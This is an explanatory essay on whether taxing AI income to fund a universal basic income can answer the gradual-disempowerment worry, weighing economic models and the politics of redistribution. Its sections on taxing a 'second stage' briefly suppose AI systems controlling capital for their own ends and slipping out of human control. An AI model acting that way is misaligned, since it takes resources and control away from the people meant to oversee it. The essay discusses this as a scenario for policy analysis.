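# Taxing AI and paying a basic income as an answer to gradual disempowerment

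## The objection and the reply to it

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to every person, with no work requirement or means test. People who expect artificial intelligence to take over most paid work have proposed it as a replacement for wages, funded by an AI tax. This means any tax that captures income from AI, whether it falls on profits, computing power or the services that AI systems sell. The proposal is now also offered as an answer to gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their work and judgement step by step, without any sudden takeover by machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this worry and set it out at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They and several writers who share their view reply that the payments would depend on people's political influence,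 which people would be losing.

### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments give people a fair amount of what they want, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on these systems' inability to run without people, a dependence they call implicit alignment. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for work has made up about 60% of US national output for over a century. Firms cater to customers who have money, and the customers have money mainly because other firms need their work. A government needs earners to tax, soldiers who will fight and officials who will carry out its orders. Culture has also depended on people, since customs and ideologies that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities.

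Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. AI could take over that work too. Firms that insist on human staff would then lose business to firms that do not, and countries would feel the same pressure from their rivals, so this could happen without anyone intending it. People also cannot count on one institution to correct another, because a company that has grown rich on automation can spend its money on lobbying and advertising to win laws and attitudes that favour more automation. Mass displacement has not yet happened, and unemployment in the United States was still low in late 2026.

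Gradual disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues mention basic income as part of the relative case, in which the labour share (the part of national income that goes to wages) is close to zero but people might still live well on investments, redistribution or a UBI. They also list progressive taxes on AI revenue among their remedies, but expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies would have strong reasons to avoid them, and a country that gave up some of the gains from AI could fall behind one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues had therefore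 anticipated the objection, and the disagreement is over how much of the problem taxes and a basic income would solve.

### The case for taxing and paying

The popular source of the plan is "Moore's Law for Everything", a March 2021 essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman (2021) expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and shift power from labour to capital, so he concluded that the state should tax capital. Each year, large companies would give an American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. The fund would distribute the proceeds to every citizen over 18.

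American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both would double in value in ten years and that the tax itwould reduce their value by 15%, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that raises $3.4 trillion, or roughly the $13,500 a year that he projected for each of 250 million adults. The economist William Gale, who debated the plan with Altman in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), loved the idea of making everybody an owner but doubted that the tax would be easy to administer.

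Altman wanted a constitutional amendment to fix the range of the tax, so that people could not keep voting themselves more money. He was guarding against voters having too much power, and he took it for granted that they would still be able to vote for larger payments.

*Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* (The Asia Business Daily, May 2026) reports that Altman no longer believes in basic income as strongly as he once did and wants people to share in the gains. Fortune (2026) described a similar shift in OpenAI's policy paper from that spring, which proposes a public wealth fund that pays returns to citizens.

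A 2023 forum essay, *The benevolence of the butcher*, made an early attack on the 2021 plan. Its title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The essay describes a world in which some 10,000 people own all the AI systems and robots, trade with one another, and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Workers could not strike effectively, because nobody would want their labour, and a robot army would fire on a revolt without hesitation. A payment scheme would therefore depend on the owners' goodwill.

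One commenter under the essay made a strong political case for the objection. States collect taxes under threat of force, so they do not depend on companies' generosity. Voters in a democracy have a formal right to control the state, so they are not asking a favour. Owners of capital also depend on the state, since nearly all of their wealth consists of legal title that police and courts have to uphold. If AI systems reliably do what their designers intended, formal authority may come to matter more than it does now, and the government has formal authority over the army and the tax office. The commenter did not believe that American democracy survives mainly because labour earns 60% of income rather than zero, but conceded that the possibility of revolts and coups restrains governments today, and that a country with automated forces might need stronger formal checks to replace that restraint.

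Tom Davidson makes the economic half of the case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the 2025 paper which he calls rough notes. He grants that people will stop earning wages, but argues that they own the capital and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to its human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among them may push their pay down to subsistence, the bare cost of running them, because more computing power is quick to build. Human income from capital would then be far larger than AI wages. If AI wages stayed high, people could tax them at more than 50% and keep the proceeds.

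If its premises hold, the last step guarantees people a large share of income. Suppose AI systems earn a share *w* of all income, the state taxes that share at a rate *t* and gives the money to people, and people own everything else. People then receive 1 − *w*(1 − *t*) of the total. If *t* is above one half, they always receive more than half, even if AI systems earn all the income. Davidson also sees no reason why competition should make AI systems owners, since someone who lets an AI run a business unsupervised can compete perfectly well and still keep the profit.

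Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of humans will own the capital, and that these dynamics point strongly towards a concentration of economic power. He also accepts that states lose a reason to put citizens first once citizens' labour has no value. But he rejects the claim that even presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control. He argues that they are few enough to coordinate, and that if AI is well aligned (reliably pursues what its users want), they would have truthful advisers to warn them. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

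For somebody living on a basic income, that dispute is about other people's income, because total human income could stay enormous while a few thousand families received nearly all of it. Davidson shows that there would be human-owned income to tax. Whether the majority could still tax it depends on the commenter's argument about formal power, and the authors' reply applies most strongly to that argument.

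### The burden moves to politics

Kulveit and colleagues begin their reply with tax revenue. Governments support education, innovation and skilled work partly because a productive population pays more tax. As AI systems produce more of the economy's output, they also supply more of the revenue, and the state has less reason to invest in its citizens. An AI tax can't remedy this, because the tax is how the state comes to rely on AI for revenue. The better a government gets at taxing AI, the less it needs to tax anyone's earnings, much like a government funded by oil.

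Rulers today also depend on the obedience of soldiers and police, so they cannot treat the population too badly. Soldiers and police come from that population and may refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. A ruler would not need to persuade automated forces, and AI surveillance could let a state break up a protest before it had any effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument to the courts and the civil service, where human officials now use discretion in applying the law. If AI systems draft and interpret the rules, people may find it hard even to understand what the state owes them.

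A basic income would reverse this dependence. Citizens who live on state payments instead of funding the state have no taxes to withhold. The state gains economic leverage over them because it can withhold the payments they rely on. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that redistribution therefore shifts the burden from the economy to the government, which is itself under pressure to drift away from what people want.

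This reply explains why a government could cut the payments with little harm to itself, but it does not show that any government would want to. Elections would survive the change in revenue, and a majority can vote for a payment whoever funds it. The change in policing and defence does more damage, because a government whose forces never refuse an order could ignore an election result it disliked. The reply is therefore much stronger for a country that has automated its army than for one that has automated only its offices. Davidson would add that a slow process gives people time to notice and respond, with AI to help them. "Gradual Disempowerment" answers that the process also weakens people's means of responding.

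Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion through economics. They argue that powerful actors who adopt general AI lose their incentive to invest in people, as some oil states have, and they call this the intelligence curse. In their account, states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. Labour-replacing AI removes the first reason and may weaken the second. Drago and Laine add that the taxes for a basic income would come largely from the leading AI companies, so a country that imposed them could fall behind one that let its companies reinvest the money. They do not treat any of this as inevitable, since institutions have inertia. They also accept that great abundance might leave people comfortable even after losing their power,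 but they doubt that such an arrangement would last and think it would rule out better futures in which people still shaped events.

### A contest over who qualifies

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has described what politics might look like once most people live on state payments. In an interview released in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that one person's earnings today do not normally reduce another's, but that payments from a common fund do. If a UBI is someone's only income, he argued, the one way to get ahead is to persuade the government to give that person's group more, and unemployed citizens would have the time to try. Altman had hoped that fast growth would calm such fights. Duvenaud grants that the fund may grow very fast but says the contest would still be zero-sum,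 because the recipients do nothing to make it grow. He expects governments to find the constant agitation intolerable and to curb people's freedom to organise.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, saw a tension in this, because the same citizens seem to be both too weak to defend their rights and such effective campaigners that the state must suppress them. Duvenaud accepted the description and said that citizens would become weak because their activism worked. Governments would crack down on it, and would no longer need people free to move about and go to work. Wiblin was not convinced that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to force a government to do this.

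A truly universal and equal payment would seem to remove much of what groups could compete for, since none could get more than another. It would still leave open how large the payment is and who counts as a person. Duvenaud calls whatever rule decides who deserves a UBI a "new fitness function", the standard that natural selection then works on. If every child brings a full payment, large families gain at the expense of small ones, and over generations the population comes to consist of descendants of those who had the most children. To keep the scheme solvent, the state would probably have to limit reproduction or decide which new beings qualify. Some of these beings might be artificial. Many users already have strong attachments to particular AI models, and Duvenaud expects some people to campaign for AI systems to have rights and resources. A government that has to rule on such claims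 is deciding which ways of life deserve support, which liberal states have mostly tried to avoid.

He does not claim that his argument is conclusive. People could also work together for a larger payment to everyone, which would not be zero-sum among them. He thinks it is a great idea to set up protections that let humans keep some of the surplus, but he thinks these protections are more fragile than they look.

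### Poor and powerless

The two sides often misunderstand each other because they conflate two predictions, that people will be poor and that people will be powerless. A basic income directly addresses the first. If the money arrives, nobody starves, and Altman's $13,500 a head and Davidson's half of all income are both figures for how much money people would get. They have little bearing on whether the recipients can change the government or stop it from changing the payment.

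The defenders also sometimes blur the line between poverty and loss of influence. Drago and Laine predict in one chapter that most people will be unable to support themselves and will have to rely, at best, on charity from the powerful, but elsewhere they allow that people could be comfortable without having power. The first forecast assumes that there is no adequate redistribution, but the objector is proposing to provide it. Relative disempowerment is harder for the objector to answer, because people lose their influence even though they receive the payments.

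Some readers may feel they could live with that. Duvenaud agrees that it might be pleasant for a long while, with cheap goods, excellent services and something like a luxury apartment for everyone. He expects trouble later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. A family on one acre would then hold resources that could run perhaps millions of virtual beings, and others might come to see the family's claim as selfish. He compares this to property taxes, which already press older people to leave houses that have become too big for them.

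Wiblin replied that humans would surely have secured some permanent share of the Earth by then, and that the planet is a trivial part of what an expanding civilisation could use. Duvenaud asked who could promise that share on everyone's behalf. A single government might protect a forest for its monkeys, but if a city grows piecemeal, whoever lives next to the last trees has a reason to clear them. He admitted that he had no decisive argument that people would ever stop collecting a small rent, but he thought they would be very exposed while they collected it.

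## Whether taxes on AI could pay for a basic income

Suppose that a government does want to pay a basic income, and leave for later whether it would go on wanting to. What it can afford then follows from a short formula:

payment per person = tax rate × AI's share of national income × national income ÷ number of recipients

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) puts the cost of paying every adult in the United States $12,000 a year at about $3.1 trillion, or roughly 11% of GDP, which was $29.35 trillion in late 2024. If everything that the owners of AI systems, data centres and robots earned from them came to 20% of GDP, or $5.9 trillion, the state would have to take 53% of those earnings to cover the cost. If they came to 60% of GDP, or $17.6 trillion, 18% would be enough. Growth would lower the rate further as long as the payment stayed fixed.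 If GDP doubled and the owners' share was 60%, the state would need to take only 9% of their AI earnings.

These rates cover only the basic income. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts existing American taxes at about 25% of GDP, and AI income would have to supply its share of that revenue as wages shrink. Adding 25 points brings the rate to 78% if AI earns a fifth of national income and 43% if it earns three fifths. A basic income could replace some existing benefits, so the true rates would be somewhat lower. Even so, AI could hardly pay for the scheme alone at the smaller share, while the rate at the larger share would be high but not unheard of.

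### Taxing consumption while people still do the consuming

The choice of tax also matters, because some taxes reduce what they tax. Korinek and Lockwood divide the income from capital into two parts. The normal return is the minimum investors require to make an investment. Anything above that is economic rent, such as the income from a plot of land or a monopoly. Taxing the normal return leads people to invest less, but taxing rent does not, since the owner would have done the same thing for less money.

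In the first of their two stages, wages shrink but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on wages could then raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when capital's share is a third, 18% when it is four fifths, and less than 5% when it is 95%.

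Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly with a tax on consumption. A constant tax on purchases works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off levy on existing wealth. At 25%, it takes a fifth of what people eventually spend, including the tax. It does not penalise saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or in ten years. If the state returned the revenue in equal payments, a high enough rate could in theory bring everyone's consumption close to equal without slowing growth. In practice, people would evade the tax or make more things for themselves. If such problems limit the rate, Korinek and Lockwood accept some taxation of the normal return on capital as a second-best tool.

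Consumption is about two thirds of American income, so raising all of today's revenue by taxing consumption would take a rate of about 37.5% on purchases. Funding the $12,000 payment as well would raise the rate to roughly 53%. Recipients would also pay the tax, so for someone with no other income, $12,000 would buy only what about $7,800 buys untaxed. The payment would have to be larger to provide the same standard of living.

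Korinek and Lockwood also want heavier taxes on rents. Besides land, they list radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly profits, which may be large if a few companies dominate AI. It is hard to tell rent from a fair reward for risk. A company that earns a huge profit on a model may have been very likely to succeed from the start, or it may be the only one of twenty companies to succeed with a similar bet.

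### Harvesting a growing stock

A consumption tax stops working once AI systems absorb much of what they produce. If a data centre's earnings go into building more data centres, the tax doesn't apply to them. Korinek and Lockwood think this second stage could arise because AI systems come to control capital and use it for their own ends, or because a few human owners already have everything they want and reinvest the rest. Either way, the state has to tax the capital itself, including the normal return it previously left untaxed.

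They compare the choice of rate to harvesting a growing tree, since whatever people take now can no longer grow. Suppose AI capital is worth 100 and grows by 20% a year before tax, and the state takes a fixed percentage of the stock at the end of each year. Its revenue is then:

| | 4% tax | 10% tax |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Ten years later | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Twenty years later | 81.3 | 55.9 |

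The 10% tax raises more money than the 4% tax for about fifteen years and less after that. The better choice depends on how much people discount the future, meaning how much less they value a benefit for each year they have to wait. In the simplest version of Korinek and Lockwood's model, the best tax rate equals the discount rate, so a public that discounts by 4% a year, a common estimate, should choose the 4% tax.

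That answer doesn't depend on the growth rate. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but people will also be richer later and need the money less, and the two effects cancel. They no longer cancel if people care more about keeping consumption even over time. In one such variant, with the same 20% growth, the best rate is about 11%.

A 4% tax takes about a quarter of the first year's growth because it falls on the whole stock. Altman's proposed 2.5% levy on company shares was the same kind of tax.

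### Robots, computing power and tokens

Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to the most commonly proposed AI taxes. An annual charge on robots or computing hardware is a tax on capital. It would discourage useful investment in the first stage, so they reserve it for the second. A tax on tokens, the units of text that an AI model produces, can work as a consumption tax and suits the first stage if only final users pay it. Governments could collect it through existing sales taxes or value-added tax (VAT), with an exemption for businesses. A company that uses AI to design a drug, for example, would be exempt because it is still producing something, and the state can tax the drug when somebody buys it.

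Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School, commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), thought the change would be less radical than Korinek and Lockwood suggested. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and Americans can deduct so many kinds of saving that their income tax resembles a consumption tax for most households. In their later version, Korinek and Lockwood accept his point that present systems might be fairly well placed. Weinzierl was also less worried than they were about taxing capital. He argued that governments everywhere do it because it makes the economic system look legitimate, and that this may be worth more than the investment lost, especially once the owners of AI have gained so much.

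He objected more strongly to the basic income. He suspected it would do little to help societies cope with the loss of work, and preferred to spend the money on large wage subsidies for activities people find meaningful. Korinek and Lockwood think tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as a structured day, or benefits for others, such as political stability.

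Weinzierl also doubted the second stage, asking why AI systems that had slipped out of human control would allow anyone to tax them. The harvesting model assumes that the state can collect the tax. Its 4% figure is therefore useful to a government that still has power over AI, but it is not evidence that governments will keep that power.

### How capable AI would have to be

Nayebi asks how productive AI must become before its profits can fund the $12,000 payment without new taxes. The model uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about work, with machines doing a fixed 42% of tasks and no new jobs appearing. The state receives 14.5% of the income from AI capital, close to the effective federal tax rate on American companies, and loses part of that to the costs of running and overseeing AI. Nayebi concludes that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation.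 It would reach that level by about 2028 if its productivity doubled every year, or by about 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

The headline result can't be right, though, because at present tax rates no level of AI capability would let Nayebi's scheme pay $12,000. To get five to six times, Nayebi has to assume that costs take at least half of the state's 14.5%, which leaves it with at most about 7% of AI's earnings. For that 7% to equal 11% of GDP, AI capital would have to earn one and a half times GDP, which is impossible. Even with no costs, it would have to earn three quarters of GDP.

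A second result holds up better. Nayebi finds that if the state took a third of AI's income, the required productivity would fall to about three times that of earlier automation. If costs took half of AI's earnings, the state would get a sixth of those earnings, so AI capital would have to earn about two thirds of GDP, which is possible in a very automated economy. This result depends more on the tax rate than on the technology.

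### A payment that keeps up

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals in a single model. In the model, production needs both physical capital, including computer chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Each is of little use without the other. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, software becomes abundant, because a company can copy it onto any machine it has, but the machines remain scarce. The machines' share of income then rises towards 100%, while the shares going to human work and AI software fall towards zero.

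A token tax falls on software, so it could reduce inequality for a while, but its effect would fade as its base shrinks relative to the economy. Taxes on hardware keep their base, so Growiec and colleagues favour capital taxes that fund a basic income, or else direct grants of capital to citizens. A consumption tax also reduces inequality in their model, but by less. Their position conflicts with Korinek and Lockwood's on the first stage, largely because Growiec and colleagues leave out how people decide to save. A capital tax therefore causes no loss of investment in their model, and that loss is Korinek and Lockwood's whole reason for delaying the tax.

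They also warn that a fixed payment soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. American GDP is about $114,000 per adult, so a $12,000 payment is a little under 11% of that. After twenty years of 10% growth, it would be 1.6%. Recipients could still buy the same goods if prices held steady, so "irrelevant" describes their share of the economy better than their standard of living. But land and energy might well become more expensive, as in the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

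Growiec and colleagues would tie the payment to total capital income, so growth would no longer lower the tax rate needed. A 9% tax was enough in the doubled economy only because recipients' share of income had halved. To keep their share the same, the rate has to stay at 18%.

AI companies have endorsed higher taxes on capital in general terms. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) quotes a 2026 suggestion from OpenAI that governments could rely more on capital gains taxes for the richest, corporate income taxes, or "targeted measures" on sustained returns from AI. The quoted passage gives no rates, so nobody can use the formula to calculate the payment these taxes would support.

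### The gap at the start

AI may displace workers before it produces much to share. Suppose a company replaces a worker who costs $60,000 a year with an AI system that costs $59,000. The worker loses $60,000 a year and the company gains $1,000, because the other $59,000 now pays for chips, buildings and electricity. Even a tax that took the company's whole gain would replace only $1,000 of the worker's lost income.

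Jackson and Kanik find the same pattern in a model where workers build the AI and a single company sells it. When firms first adopt AI, the seller's profits are smaller than the displaced workers' losses, so even a 100% tax on those profits would not cover the losses. In the worked example, profits equal the losses only when AI is about six times as productive as it was when firms first adopted it.

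In the meantime, the $59,000 is still income for somebody, including the engineers who build AI and the owners of the land, power and equipment it uses. Jackson and Kanik show that a tax on the workers who gain could compensate those who lose throughout the transition, because total wages rise. They think the same logic extends to the owners of other scarce inputs. In their model, displaced workers find other jobs at lower pay, so the result applies to early automation, not to a world without work. It suggests that a tax confined to AI companies' profits would be too narrow in the early years.

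They also find that breaking the seller's monopoly increases the total available for redistribution, since a monopolist limits the supply of AI to keep its price up. Nayebi, by contrast, argues that monopoly helps because it produces profits that the state can seize. A government that followed Nayebi would protect high prices to increase its own revenue.

A state could also borrow until the surplus arrives, as governments did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Borrowing the whole $3.1 trillion a year for five years would add $15.5 trillion to American public debt before interest, or a little over half of GDP. That is a lot to add to debts that the pandemic and ageing populations have already increased. But industries will probably not all automate at once, so revenue from the first could support workers in the next, and the state would need to borrow only whatever that revenue didn't cover. Lenders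 would still have to believe that the state could tax the later boom.

### Capital that can leave

The later boom may happen in another country, because data centres and company headquarters can move to countries with lower taxes far more easily than workers can. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect robots to end labour's role as a check on inherited wealth. Today, extra machines lose value when there are too few people to operate them. Robots that need no operators would stay useful however many there were, so their owners' share of income would approach 100%, and the most patient investors would become far richer than everyone else. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) quotes Trammell and Patel calling a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". The tax has to be global because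 capital would otherwise move to countries without it.

In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that their whole scenario makes sense, because he expects AI systems, not human heirs, to end up with the capital. If their premises do hold, he argues, the world would be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort, provided the state could still enforce it. His goal is more modest than that of Trammell and Patel, who want to stop a few families from owning galaxies. A basic income only has to meet the modest goal, and a small tax gives companies little reason to move. But a small tax is enough only late in the process, once the world is that rich. A country that needs 43% of AI income, as in the American example, runs a serious risk of losing companies to a neighbour that takes 15%.

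A government could reduce the danger by taxing things that cannot move. A VAT on AI services is charged where the customer lives, wherever the data centre is. Land cannot move either, but income from all natural resources is less than 5% of total income, according to Trammell and Patel (cited by Growiec and colleagues). Even a 100% tax on it would therefore cover less than half of the $12,000 basic income.

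In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, countries agree to cap the production of robots and computing power, auction tradable permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues consider this equivalent to a capital tax that funds an indexed basic income, but harder to evade, particularly if states monitor the zones where they allow such industry. The scheme still depends on an international agreement, and a much more ambitious one than an agreement on a common tax rate.

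### Everyone else

Most of the world's people live outside the few countries where AI companies earn their profits. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 8 billion people would cost $96 trillion, which is most of what the world economy now produces. Even $1,000 each would cost $8 trillion, more than a quarter of American GDP. If world output grew tenfold, $96 trillion would be less than a tenth of it, but the money would still have to cross borders on an unprecedented scale. Helping only the poorest would cost far less, though the payment would no longer be universal. Economists have put the cost of lifting everyone out of extreme poverty at under $300 billion, or about 1% of American GDP.

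In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust argues that countries should start planning now for a global dividend system that would spread concentrated AI wealth across borders. Without something like it, governments behind the technological frontier would have to rely on what they could tax at home. Growiec and colleagues point out that for people in such a country it makes no difference whether AI's income goes to foreign shareholders or to an AI system that answers to nobody, because neither spends it there. The state could still charge VAT on the AI services its residents buy, but they would buy less as their wages fell.

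## Whether governments would keep paying

A government that can afford a basic income may still decide to stop paying it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face pressure to stop, because the state would have to support citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needs. Their argument assumes that states share wealth because people have leverage, meaning they can harm the interests of those in power. Economists have explained redistribution in two different ways, and leverage is central to only one.

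### The middle voter

In *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981), Meltzer and Richard imagine an economy in which people differ only in how much they can earn. The state takes the same percentage of everyone's earnings and returns the money in equal payments, much like a basic income funded by a flat tax. People vote on the tax rate. The less someone earns, the higher the rate they want, so the voter with the middle income decides.

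Suppose average income is 100 without any tax and falls by 1 for each percentage point of tax, because people work less. At a rate of 20%, average income is 80 and everyone receives 16. A middle voter who earns 60 at that rate won't support a higher one, since another point would cost them about 0.6 and raise the payment by the same amount. A middle voter who earns nothing pays no tax at any rate, so they will support raising the rate to 50%, where the payment reaches its maximum of 25.

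If AI took away most people's wages, the median voter would have no earnings, and the payment would rise to the most the tax could fund without anyone having to strike or riot. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, rests on a similar assumption that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, so the remedies for losing political influence are political.

The evidence for this theory is weak. Gouveia and Masia, in *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?*, found little sign that more unequal American states redistributed more between 1979 and 1991. Rich countries with similar inequality also redistribute very different amounts. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, compares their Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has it all. In 2019, taxes and benefits lowered the coefficient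 from 0.505 to 0.395 in the United States and from 0.512 to 0.273 in Finland, a drop more than twice as large.

Meltzer and Richard also left capital out of their model, a serious omission when the question is about AI. In *Inequality and the Size of Government*, Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) added it and studied fifteen rich countries between 1960 and 2007. They used the income share of the top 1% as a stand-in for inequality in capital income. When that share rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the data), government spending was lower by about 2.6% of GDP. After they accounted for this, higher wage inequality was associated with bigger government, as Meltzer and Richard had predicted.

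The result from Luo and colleagues looks bad for the basic income, because automation would mostly produce capital inequality. But they explain it by the difficulty of taxing capital, and their model assumes that capital goes untaxed. If states found a way to tax AI, the middle voter would again have something to gain. They also mention a rival theory, in which the same pattern arises because very rich people buy political influence. In that case, a better tax would not be enough.

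### Paying under threat

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) model a country where a rich elite holds all the power and the poor can only revolt. Revolt is possible in some years and hopeless in others. In a dangerous year the elite can offer money, but everybody knows it will stop paying once the danger has passed. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is not credible because whoever made it will later have no reason to keep it. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem because they can then set future taxes themselves.

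Britain is their main example. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time amid unrest or the fear of it. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, said he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927.

An example with invented numbers shows what automation could do to such a bargain. Paying the population costs the elite 10 a year. If it stops paying, its expected loss is the chance of resistance multiplied by the damage resistance would do. Before automation, people are quite likely to resist, and a general strike or a mutiny would do great damage. After automation, strikes do little harm, and automated forces can deal with a revolt. Elections and courts can add a penalty. Suppose the elite would lose 30 if it lost office or a court case, but has some chance of getting away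 with ignoring the result.

| | Expected loss from stopping | Cost of paying | Elite's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | 10 | Pay |
| After automation | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 10 | Stop |
| After, if elections and courts bind half the time | 1.6 + 0.5 × 30 = 16.6 | 10 | Pay |
| After, if they bind a fifth of the time | 1.6 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 | 10 | Stop |

Elections and courts need only a little more than a 28% chance of holding to keep the payments going here. But the payments now depend almost entirely on these institutions, whereas before automation the threat of resistance was enough on its own.

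Growth might also make a fixed payment such a small share of the elite's income that ordinary decency, or a wish to avoid trouble, would be enough to keep them paying. This argument does not apply to the indexed payment that Growiec and colleagues recommend.

Automation may also make repression more attractive. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of research on how AI systems behave and affect society, describes a model in which automation and repression are complements, meaning that more of one increases the benefit of the other. An elite in that position would have a reason to suppress resistance rather than just wait for it to weaken.

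### What keeps a vote in force

Once the poor have the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a poor voter sets the tax rate, as in Meltzer and Richard's. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can later take the vote away. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that it is hard to exclude people once they have voting rights and parties of their own.

So in both models, a secure democracy pays. The disagreement is over what makes it secure, particularly whether votes would still influence the government if strikes and revolts no longer did. Meltzer and Richard don't address this because their model assumes that the state does whatever the deciding voter chooses. If fear of revolt won people the vote, the same fear may still protect it, but that further inference is not part of the 2000 model.

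The history in the paper gives some reason for worry. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and fell to a coup in 1851. In Germany nearly all adult men could vote after 1870, but landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers. Both systems were young and had powerful enemies, though. A country that has held elections for a century has courts, parties and habits that the French republic had no time to build, but nobody has seen what happens when such a country stops needing its people.

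### Pensioners, taxpayers and rival politicians

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that almost every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour the market does not value, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. They see no law of nature that would prevent these transfers from continuing indefinitely, and think the leverage argument may be too fatalistic.

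Pensioners are an imperfect comparison for people on a basic income. Pensioners vote, and most of them once worked and feel they have earned their pensions. Today's workers expect to grow old, so they have a reason to keep the system going. The owners of AI companies would have no such reason to fund a basic income, since few of them would expect to live on one. Pensioners also live in states that still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, many of whom would object if their elderly parents went hungry.

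Government support for people with severe lifelong disabilities is better evidence for the optimists. Many of these people have never earned a wage and could not threaten anybody, yet governments still support them. Some of that support is insurance, because any worker might become disabled, but self-interest is unlikely to explain all of it. However, it costs far less than a payment to everyone, and taxpayers who are generous to a minority may be less willing to support the whole population.

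Trammell and Ho also describe how taxpayers enforce the rules on one another. If one rich citizen evades taxes, the others' taxes fund the legal system that forces that person to pay. The others keep paying because the same would happen to them if they stopped. This works without workers having to threaten a strike.

Penalties that owners impose on each other can deter any one of them from refusing to pay the tax, but can't stop them all from agreeing to abolish it. Suppose a hundred owners each owe 10 and anyone who refuses faces a penalty of 30. Nobody will refuse alone. But if all hundred decide together to end the tax, each saves 10 and nobody is left who wants to impose the penalty. If the people at the top are few enough to coordinate against losing control to AI, as Davidson expects, they can also more easily agree to stop paying everybody else. Trammell and Ho concede that people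 might want a stronger guarantee than a balance among the wealthy, which a shock or a renegotiation could upset.

Elections give recipients a way to defend the payments. If most voters lived on them and a government cut them, a rival could easily win by promising to restore them. To keep the cut in place, the government would have to keep the rival off the ballot, persuade people that the cut was necessary, or ignore the result. All of these have happened somewhere, but anyone who predicts that the payments would end has to explain how they would happen in a country where they are now rare. It isn't enough to show that a government might be tempted because it no longer needs its citizens.

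A government could also avoid the fight by letting the payment fall behind economic growth. Ova uses research on how people react to losses to argue that they join revolts only after a sharp break in living standards, and that the chance to revolt closes within about four to nine years as they get used to their new position. Those figures are rough because they come from a theoretical model with assumed values. Still, a basic income that stays fixed while the economy grows causes no sharp break. Voters might well notice, since parties do fight elections over whether pensions keep pace with wages, but a dispute over how the payment is adjusted would be less urgent to them than being unable to buy food.

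### The record of oil states

The closest thing to a test comes from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a source such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. Drago and Laine based their idea of an "intelligence curse" on this comparison. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports relative to GDP was associated with a drop of 0.49 points on a 0-to-10 democracy scale over the next five years. A state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points.

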